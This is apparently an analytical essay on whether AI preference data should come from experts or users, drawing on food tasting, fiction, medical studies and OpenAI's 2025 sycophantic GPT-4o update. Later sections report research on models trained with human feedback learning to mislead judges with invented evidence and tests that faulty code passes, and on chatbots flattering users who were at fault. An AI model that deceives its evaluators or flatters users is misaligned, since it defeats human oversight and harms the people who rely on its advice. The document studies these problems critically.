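The percentages measure agreement with a fallible professional, so everyone's true accuracy is probably higher. If the professionals' mistakes are independent too, the figures correspond to an accuracy of about 86% for a professional and 71% for an assessor. Five assessors at 71% would together reach 85%, so the correction hardly changes the result. Far more of the Turk workers who looked for planted errors would be needed, about 27 at 62% each, to match one freelancer at 90%.

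How much a majority vote improves on a single rater depends on whether the raters' errors are independent. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of answers, 25 include a smoothly written worse answer with an error that no untrained rater notices, so they all pick it. On the other 75, each rater is right 87% of the time. Each rater is then right about 65% of the time overall, a majority of seven is right 74% of the time, and a majority of a thousand is right no more than 75% of the time. Hiring more of these raters would therefore never match a single expert who is right 80% of the time.

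Real raters seem to share some errors. The Turk workers' kappa was 0.15. If half of the summaries contained an error, people who were right 62% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach a kappa of about 0.06. The higher figure suggests that the workers tended to misjudge the same summaries, although it comes from a small recruitment test.

The evidence is stronger for judgments of empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had three experts and a varying number of crowd workers assess 200 conversations in which one person supported another. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 questions. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 among the experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts.

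Averaging several crowd workers' ratings did not close the gap, as one would expect if most of them were biased in the same direction. The crowd workers for one of the four sets of conversations had received an hour of training, but that did not close the gap either. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings. Only one of four crowd workers agreed, and another thought the reply validated those feelings.

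But the experts may not have been right about everything. For six questions about how supported a person felt, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had received the support. The crowd agreed with these recipients better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against the experts' 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the recipients may simply both have been generous. Still, a person knows better than an expert whether a reply made them feel understood. The crowd's generosity is clearly an error only on questions about what a reply contains, such as whether it asked the person to say more.

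Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked raters whether an AI model's reply to a distressed person endorsed that person's own account of events, for example by agreeing about who was to blame. Two clinically trained raters both saw endorsement in 30 instances. About three lay raters also judged each reply, and a majority of them saw endorsement in 18 of those 30 instances (60%).

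With only 30 instances, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The two clinically trained raters also agreed only moderately on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. But they agreed on all 30 of these instances, so these should have been the easier ones to spot. Endorsement can be appropriate, but it can also be a form of sycophancy, and a developer who relied on majority votes of lay raters to find it would miss much of it.

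### Raters who disagree with themselves

Before asking whether raters agree with others, a developer can ask whether they agree with themselves. In the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users repeated 68% of their choices after three days. This sounds worse than it is, because a repeat can fail if either of the two choices was a slip. If a person has a settled preference and expresses it with probability s each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is

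s² + (1 − s)²

This equals 0.68 when s is 0.8. On that simple model, the users chose the answer they really preferred about 80% of the time. The estimate is rough, and it cannot show whether trained raters are more consistent, because nobody gave the same pairs to trained raters and tested them again. For AI answers, this half of the dispute remains largely untested. (Change over months is a separate matter.)

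Some raters in larger datasets contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such contradictions in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found that one person had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also examined *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Americans rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

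Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if a developer removed the inconsistent raters. No rater in *PluriHarms* had rated the same request twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly, by theme.

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

A rater whose scores vary less on requests about self-harm than on requests in general gets a ratio below 1. A ratio near 1 means the scores varied about as much on that theme as they did overall. The researchers split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew five at random, and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful, using a score of 50 as the cut-off. They report that keeping only the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

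The paper's appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. Dropping either half changed some verdicts, which suggests that many were close to begin with. A reversed verdict is not necessarily a correction, because nobody knows which requests were truly harmful.

This measure of inconsistency uses different requests on a single theme, so it cannot separate a rater's response to real differences between requests from inconsistency in scoring the same request. Suppose one rater gives 95 to every request about weapons, while another gives 10 to a question about medieval swords and 95 to a request for a bomb recipe. The second rater is doing the better job but gets the higher inconsistency score. By contrast, when López-López and colleagues tested their olive tasters,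 they looked for people whose scores varied between samples but stayed the same for repeats of one sample.

There is stronger evidence that less consistent raters are more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm scores was −0.65. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves would have had similar averages. Whatever the inconsistency measure captures, adding more people who score high on it would push the verdict towards "harmless".

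Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent from age, education, politics, personality and other traits, but these explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A developer therefore can't select consistent raters by these traits and has to test them. The researchers suggest repeating some items during normal work. For a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight would produce a better reward model.

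## Do experts and users prefer the same things?

A developer can hire a few experts instead of asking users if the two groups have the same tastes. Otherwise, the experts' choices will train a model to please experts. Food researchers have tested whether tastes match by comparing experts' ratings of a product with ordinary consumers' enjoyment of it, and other researchers have recently made similar comparisons for AI-written fiction and medical advice.

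### Bitter oil and expensive wine

Experts broadly agree that a good olive oil is fruity, bitter and pungent (it burns slightly in the throat), though official panels may disagree about borderline oils. In 2011 Claudia Delgado and Jean-Xavier Guinard, sensory scientists at the University of California, Davis, compared how experts and 110 olive oil consumers in Northern California rated 22 oils sold as extra virgin. According to UC Davis' *Olive oil study shows some consumers like it rancid*, 74% of the consumers disliked the oils that experts considered high-quality, and 44% liked rancid flavours, which should disqualify an oil from the extra virgin grade.

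Many consumers, though not a majority, therefore liked rancid oil. Experts and consumers disagreed more widely about bitterness and pungency, which experts count as merits. Olive Oil Times reports that consumers liked oils less when they were bitter or pungent, and more when they had fruity flavours such as nutty, buttery or grassy notes. An expert's overall verdict thus combines one quality that consumers enjoy with two that most of them dislike, which helps explain why it predicted their scores poorly. The experts' separate scores for fruitiness and bitterness would be more useful to a producer, because preference mapping can give bitterness a negative weight.

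Guinard suspects that the consumers had got used to bad oil. An earlier UC Davis test had found that 69% of the oils marketed as extra virgin in the United States did not qualify for the grade. The tasting did not test this explanation, but other evidence is consistent with it. *Sensory and Decision Process Dynamics*, Arbeláez-Mejía's doctoral thesis from the olive-growing province of Jaén in Spain, finds that people in oil-producing regions tolerate bitterness and pungency better than people elsewhere. But the two groups differ in many other ways, so familiarity may not be the only reason.

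The thesis also describes a case where experts and consumers agreed. In its tasting experiments, untrained consumers could tell oils of different quality apart and preferred the better ones, although they would not pay more for them. Experts were more sensitive to the differences, but the two groups were about equally confident in their judgments. Expert ratings may therefore predict what some consumers like but not others. A producer who relied on the Californian results in Jaén could easily remove a flavour that local customers want.

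For wine, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, analysed 17 blind tastings in which 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines. The bottles cost between $1.65 and $150, and neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which was which. Tasters rated each wine from 1 ("Bad") to 4 ("Great") before discussing it. About 12% of them had some wine training, such as a sommelier course. The researchers fitted a line to each group's ratings, where ln is the natural logarithm:

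untrained tasters: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

trained tasters: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

The equations predict that untrained tasters would rate a $10 bottle 2.23 and a $100 bottle 2.12, while trained tasters would rate them 2.10 and 2.30. On the 100-point scale that wine magazines use, a tenfold increase in price lowers the untrained tasters' rating by about four points and raises the trained tasters' by about seven.

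The difference between the groups is fairly well established (p = 0.015), but the trained tasters' liking for expensive wine is less certain, since chance alone would produce a slope that steep nearly one time in ten. Price and training together explained only 0.5% of the variation in ratings, so knowing that a taster has taken a sommelier course barely helps predict how much that person will like a particular glass. Price is also an imperfect stand-in for expert opinion, and no separate panel of experts rated these 523 wines.

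Some people cannot taste the differences that experts value in wine. Goldstein and colleagues cite triangle tests by Weil in which the two wines differed about tenfold in price. Tasters picked the odd glass out 41% of the time in one test and 40% in another, compared with 33% for guessing. Those who succeeded were about as likely to prefer the cheaper wine as the expensive one, so even consumers who noticed the difference did not share the experts' preference.

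### Writers and general readers judge the same fiction

The most thorough comparison for AI concerns literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage, and had no time limit.

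AI models did the same job in two ways. In the first, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions the writers had received. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI passage, covering 50 authors. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They paired each resulting passage with three human ones, making 90 pairs.

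Three of the MFA writers and 19 to 21 general readers judged each pair. The writers never judged pairs that included their own work, and the general readers were drawn from 516 college graduates on Prolific. Nobody knew which passage came from a machine. To judge quality, readers chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the real author's text and chose the passage closer to it. The readers made 10,920 judgments in total.

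Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. Their ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and values above 1 favour the AI. The ratio is the square of the odds that readers choose the AI passage, so it can make their preference look stronger than it is. If they choose the AI passage 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the odds ratio is 9. The table's percentages for the prompted models are calculated from this formula, while those for the fine-tuned models are the study's own estimates, which also fit it.

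| Comparison | MFA writers: odds ratio | MFA writers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

The MFA writers rated the quality of the prompted models' writing below that of people's, while the general readers rated it higher. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing, and the gap between them on quality narrowed from about 30 percentage points to 12. The writers' preference was modest, however, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 63%.

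The writers seem to have been reacting to features that mark a text as machine-made. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the writers were much less likely to choose those with a high detection score, while the general readers did not penalise them. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of this effect. The writers' objection largely went away once fine-tuning had removed the machine-like features.

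The design has some weaknesses. The MFA writers judged passages written by people with the same training, and they may have favoured habits that such programmes teach, so outside editors or critics might have chosen differently. The general readers were paid to read passages they hadn't chosen, which makes them more like crowd workers than like fans of Atwood or Han Kang. The study also used only 30 fine-tuned passages, and all the models are now old. Current models may write very differently, but the two groups still disagreed about the same texts.

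A much larger group gave a result similar to the general readers'. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. These readers chose to take the quiz, so they aren't a random sample, but they weren't paid.

### Noise or varied taste?

The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. On the quality of the prompted passages, their kappa was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA writers. For the fine-tuned passages, the figures were 0.12 and 0.67. Two general readers who saw the same prompted pair would pick the same passage about 55% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. Two MFA writers would agree about 77% of the time, compared with 61% by chance.

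The general readers' low kappa could come from guessing or from firm but differing tastes, and kappa alone isn't enough to tell which. A supporter of trained raters might take it as evidence of guessing, but Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement because people's literary tastes vary.

Repeat judgments would help settle this, but Chakrabarty and colleagues did not collect any. If carelessness were the whole explanation, a reader who saw a pair twice would choose the same passage only about 55% of the time, no more often than two different readers do. A figure like the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would mean both explanations were partly true.

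Some evidence suggests that the general readers were not purely guessing. Random choices would have favored the AI passage about half the time, and the readers preferred the AI passages for quality too strongly for chance to explain. The researchers also asked people to explain each choice in two or three sentences and excluded those who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. These checks removed some careless readers, but a careful reader can still be unsure which of two good passages is better.

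Professionals also disagree when a choice depends on values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) surveyed 25 physicians on what to do in 50 cases that involved conflicting values. Agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 38% to 82% of the cases, and the overall kappa was 0.244. The paper plausibly treats this as real disagreement over values, but the researchers put each case to every physician only once, so they can't tell how much of the disagreement came from physicians who would have answered differently if asked again.

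Low agreement doesn't make a group's average useless. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of n people from the agreement between individuals:

reliability = n × kappa / [1 + (n − 1) × kappa]

A reliability of 1 would mean that another group of the same size and kind would rate the pairs the same way. The reliability is 0.62 for 19 general readers with a kappa of 0.08, and 0.68 for three MFA writers with a kappa of 0.41. Nineteen general readers are therefore nearly as good a guide to general readers at large as three MFA writers are to other MFA writers. This holds whether raters disagree because they rate inconsistently or because they have different tastes, but if their tastes differ, the average will still be a poor guide to what any one reader wants.

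### What each group rewards

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) compared readers' tastes using five existing datasets, which together contained 1,471 stories by people and AI models and ratings from 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that person would rate higher, and recorded which features the predictions depended on most.

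A program then sorted the readers into two groups by these features, without knowing who was an expert. One group consisted mainly of lay readers. Their choices depended on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading, and they tended to like elaborate sentences in a text that was still easy to follow. The other group consisted mainly of critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and shifts of feeling. The human-written stories they liked were less cheerful on average, and neighbouring sentences in them were less closely connected in meaning. Literature students fell into both groups.

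The share of judgments that favoured AI fell steeply in datasets with more expert readers.

| Judges | Source of the human texts | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | 58% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 23% |
| Editors, scholars and instructors | The novelist Patricio Pron | 13% |
| Critics and professional writers | *The New Yorker* | 2% |

These figures exaggerate the effect of expertise, because the experts also compared AI texts with stronger human writing. The business students compared them with the work of average writers, and they too might have preferred stories from *The New Yorker*. The AI models also differed between datasets. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave both groups the same passages, so their gap of about 30 points is a better estimate of the effect of expertise.

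The division of readers into two groups may also partly reflect the texts they read. Everyone in a dataset judged texts from the same collection, which alone could make their profiles similar. Still, the features Marco and colleagues identify fit the results of the fiction experiment. A polished, upbeat, easy-to-follow passage could well please a general reader but seem mechanical to a novelist.

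### Patients and physicians

Fiction is an extreme case because there is no correct way to write a paragraph. Patients and medical professionals have more reason to want the same thing. Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, collected 200 real questions about weight-loss surgery and had GPT-4o and two specialists answer them. Another specialist rated the answers without knowing who had written them, and 189 patients in Germany each compared the answers to ten questions.

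Overall, 65% of patients preferred the AI's answers, 19% preferred the physicians', and the rest rated them equally. The specialist mostly agreed. On easy questions, the specialist gave the top score for quality to 90% of the AI's answers and 62% of the physicians'. On questions of medium difficulty, the figures were 83% and 61%, and on the 13 hard questions there was no significant difference.

The patients and the specialist agreed less on the details. Patients rated the AI's answers as much more complete than the physicians' (4.5 out of 5, against 3.4), whereas the specialist found them similarly complete. The AI's answers were more than twice as long, and patients may have mistaken length for completeness. The specialist also judged that 13 of the AI's answers and nine of the physicians' needed correcting. One of the AI's answers left out critical information and could have been dangerous.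 Because these problems were few, an overall preference would hardly reflect them.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) reports another comparison, in which three evaluators, described as a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert, judged 70 pairs of answers to questions about medicines, with one answer in each pair from a physician and one from a chatbot. The beginner preferred the physician's answer in 69 cases, the advanced evaluator in 68 and the expert in all 70, so expertise hardly affected the preference. The evaluators differed more about errors. The beginner found false information in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. The beginner would therefore have been a good substitute for the expert in choosing the better answer, but not in checking the facts. These results do not show what patients would have preferred.

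Different kinds of judges also agree about empathy. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review combining many studies, AI answers generally matched or exceeded physicians' in expressed empathy, whether the judges were patients, clinicians or third parties. AI answers scored about one standard deviation higher on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI answer would seem more empathetic than about 84% of the physicians' answers.

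Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found that experts and users differed more. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand.

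This is weaker evidence of different tastes than it may seem. The physicians rated medical accuracy and possible harm, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, usefulness for taking action and ease of understanding, so their scores could differ without the two groups disagreeing. Afolabi and colleagues also limited the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its marks for completeness. But the result suggests that laypeople's ratings would have done little to help a developer choose the most accurate model.

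Developers can't solve that problem just by asking professionals which answers they prefer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses 26,804 blind choices between AI answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated answers separately for accuracy and harmlessness. It concludes that the clinicians' preferences were a poor proxy for clinical safety. Experts asked only which answer is better may, like patients, be rewarding qualities other than safety.

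### Why more experts cannot close a gap in taste

Suppose a developer wants to know how much more users, on average, like answer A than answer B. The developer asks several judges and averages their estimates. Rater bias can throw that average off, and so can random error. When the judges' random errors are independent, the expected squared error is

error = bias² + variance / n

Here n is the number of judges, and the variance measures how widely individual estimates scatter around the group's average. To derive the formula, let b be the bias and e the random error of the average. The squared error is (b + e)² = b² + 2be + e². The random error averages to zero, so the middle term does too. That leaves b² plus the average of e², which is the variance divided by n, so hiring more judges shrinks only the second term.

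In an invented example, experts' ratings have a variance of 0.25, but their average rating differs from users' by 0.3. Randomly chosen users have no bias as a group, because the developer wants to know the users' average, but the variance of their ratings is four times as high, at 1.

| Number of judges | Error with experts | Error with users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.140 | 0.200 |
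| 12 | 0.111 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.010 |

Experts are the better choice for the developer with five judges, even though their taste differs from that of users, but users are better with nine or more. Adding experts can never bring the error below 0.09, the square of their bias, while 12 users are enough to get below it.

The fiction study provides figures for the formula. Suppose a publisher wants to estimate how often general readers would prefer a prompted model's passage for quality. The MFA writers' answer is off by about 0.3, so their mean squared error can't fall below about 0.09, however many of them are asked. A single reader's choice, counted as 1 for the AI and 0 for the human, has a variance of about 0.24, so three general readers chosen at random would give a better estimate than any number of MFA writers. For the fine-tuned model, the gap is only 0.12 and the floor is about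 0.014, and it takes 15 general readers to get below it. The closer the experts' taste is to the users', the more users it takes to improve on the experts' estimate.

A developer who knows the experts' bias can correct for it. For example, an olive oil company that knows how much experts overvalue bitterness can subtract that amount from their ratings. But the company has to ask consumers what they like to learn that amount, and a correction based on one group of consumers may not suit another. About a quarter of the Californians did not share the majority's dislike of the experts' favourites, and the experts' ratings might need no correction for people in Jaén.

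The calculation also holds only if the aim is to predict what users like, which may not be the right aim. If the developer wants to know which of two answers gives the correct dose of a medicine, patients may be the biased raters rather than experts.

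## Do users approve of what serves them?

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, not that the answer did them any good. A developer who trains a model on approval assumes that the two usually go together. The Californians who like rancid olive oil come to little harm from it, but people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, where a bad answer can hurt them. The assumption failed for OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update that users had liked in tests and withdrew it within days.

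### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI trains its chatbot on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory.

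Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. Some of the experienced model designers who talked to it said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. It had to weigh the users' approval against the testers' unease, and it decided to launch the model.

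OpenAI began releasing the new version of the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that its changes to the model each looked beneficial separately, but together may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thinks users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the thumbs signal had degraded the model's safety behaviour, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's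 own explanation makes.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless one at a time could do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The model learns from the total:

reward = main signal + w × approval

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once w, the relative weight on approval, exceeds two thirds. Suppose each of three changes in effect adds 0.3 to w. Testing any one of them alone reveals no problem, because w is only 0.3 and the honest answer still scores higher, 1.06 to 0.84. With all three in place, w is 0.9 and the flattering answer scores higher, 1.32 to 1.18.

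The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If people like flattery, they will reward it in training and again in the trial. Meta's approach had less of this overlap. It judged users' thumbs-up too risky to optimize directly, so it trained mostly on raters' judgments and used feedback from users to check the result.

OpenAI now says it will block a launch over qualitative concerns even when user tests look good. That is a reasonable response to this failure, but one correct hunch does not show that the testers are reliable. OpenAI does not report how often they had similar concerns about updates that turned out well.

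User approval can mislead a developer for several reasons. Users may be unable to tell that an answer is wrong. They may understand an answer and like it even though it harms them. Or they may rate an answer before they know the results of following it. OpenAI's account does not separate these reasons, but a developer needs to, because a fact-checker would solve only the first problem.

### Answers that people cannot check

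If people can't tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, training on their approval could teach a model to persuade. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models of the time. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. People then judged whether the work was correct, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after the training.

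These judges were better prepared than most crowd workers. The 35 who judged the story questions came from Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs. All of them practised first and were paid more for correct verdicts, but they had only three minutes for each argument or ten minutes for each program.

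| Task | Source of the reward in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' errors before | Judges' errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Evaluators' judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions | Users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests of each program | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

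The judges approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, although it was barely more accurate. On the story questions in the top row, the judges' verdicts became less accurate than a coin toss. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the story, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks people tend to run.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later replication attempt by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the cause. They found that the code had cut the stories so short that the remaining text did not contain the answers to 86% to 88% of the questions, and that the reward model received no story at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not detect its wrong answers.

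Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not reappear. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges.

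The original study is therefore weak evidence that normal training on raters' judgments makes models misleading. It may better show what happens when models are trained on users' feedback. A reward model that has never seen the story, much like a patient who asks about a drug without having seen the trials, can reward only what sounds right. The comparison is imperfect because a modern chatbot can often give the correct answer, which may also be the most convincing one. But Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, and they treat annotators' feedback as importantly different.

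The replication also doesn't affect the original study's findings about people. The judges accepted 65% of wrong answers to the story questions after the model had one kind of training, up from 41%, and 70% after it had the other, up from 47%. Educated readers with money at stake often missed a well-argued error even though they had the story in front of them. They had three minutes, which was not enough to read several thousand words, let alone check an argument against them. The students who judged the programs could write their own tests and run the code, but they also made more errors after the model was trained.

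### Advice that people like too much

More time to check helps little with a question such as "Was I wrong to leave my friend waiting?" The person asking knows the facts better than anyone, but may prefer whichever answer takes their side.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 prompts in which people asked for advice or described something they had done or might do. On average, the models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than humans did. Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of the cases.

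Three experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or a critical model over eight rounds. The table shows the effect of flattery, compared with criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

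| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rating of the answer's quality | Willingness to return for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

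People who had read flattering replies were more certain they were right and less willing to apologize or change their behaviour. They also trusted the flattering model more and often described it as objective or fair. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

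Each participant talked to only one version, so "preferred" here means that the flattering model's users gave higher ratings on average than the critical model's users. The difference was modest. If ratings in the live chat follow a bell curve, there is about a 59% chance that a random user of the flattering model would give a higher rating than a random user of the critical model. But the difference is a bias, so adding users will not remove it, and training on their ratings would push the chatbot towards flattery.

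The evidence of harm is less direct than the evidence of liking. Cheng and colleagues asked people just after the conversation what they intended to do, and did not find out whether anyone later made up with a friend. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem to the extent that the forum's verdicts are reliable. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic.

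Records of real use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases in which the model might distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. Examples include confirming a user's belief that they are the target of a conspiracy and writing all of a user's messages in a romance. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the potential for these effects was moderate or severe.

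Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may come from satisfied users who wanted someone else to decide. But some users who sent messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me", so their earlier approval was a mistake by their own later standards.

These cases are also hard to see in an average. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had the potential for severe distortion of reality, the most common of the severe problems. If such conversations doubled, the overall share of thumbs-up would barely change, and the small change would look like an improvement to the developer.

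### Paid raters reward flattery too

Supporters of feedback from ordinary users can reply that hiring raters does not get rid of the problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and others, 2023) as evidence that human evaluators approve flawed answers when the answers are sycophantic. The 2023 paper predates current models, but it describes a weakness in the evaluators.

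Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the reply, because people with no stake in a conflict still preferred flattery. The 1,605 people who judged advice about an imagined conflict rated flattery higher by 0.64 and 0.90 points, and those who discussed their own conflicts rated it higher by 0.46. The materials differed too much to show that outsiders are more drawn to flattery. The outsiders had also been asked to put themselves in the person's place, which a hired rater need not do.

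Reward models can have the same flaw. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used invented prompts to test one trained explicitly to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the response with more potential to take over the user's judgment.

Trained raters may do better if they check replies for specific features. Asking them which reply is better encourages them to favor whatever pleases the user. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which a rater can check regardless of whether they like the reply. Clinically trained raters in *What Users Cannot See* likewise noticed endorsements that most lay raters missed. Any advantage trained raters have comes from knowing what to look for, not from being paid.

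### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Experts who overrule users' preferences to protect them can also mistake their own taste for the users' welfare. The later history of GPT-4o is a good test of this worry. OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but users protested so strongly that the company restored it as an option within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

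*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X from nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, for example in creative work. Many objected to losing the choice. One post compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who tells a child, "you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

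For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from eight months of the protest over GPT-4o. A language model classified the posts and found that 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count towards up to two reasons. Of these posts, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% cited GPT-4o's style and quality of response, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% cited the lack of an equal replacement.

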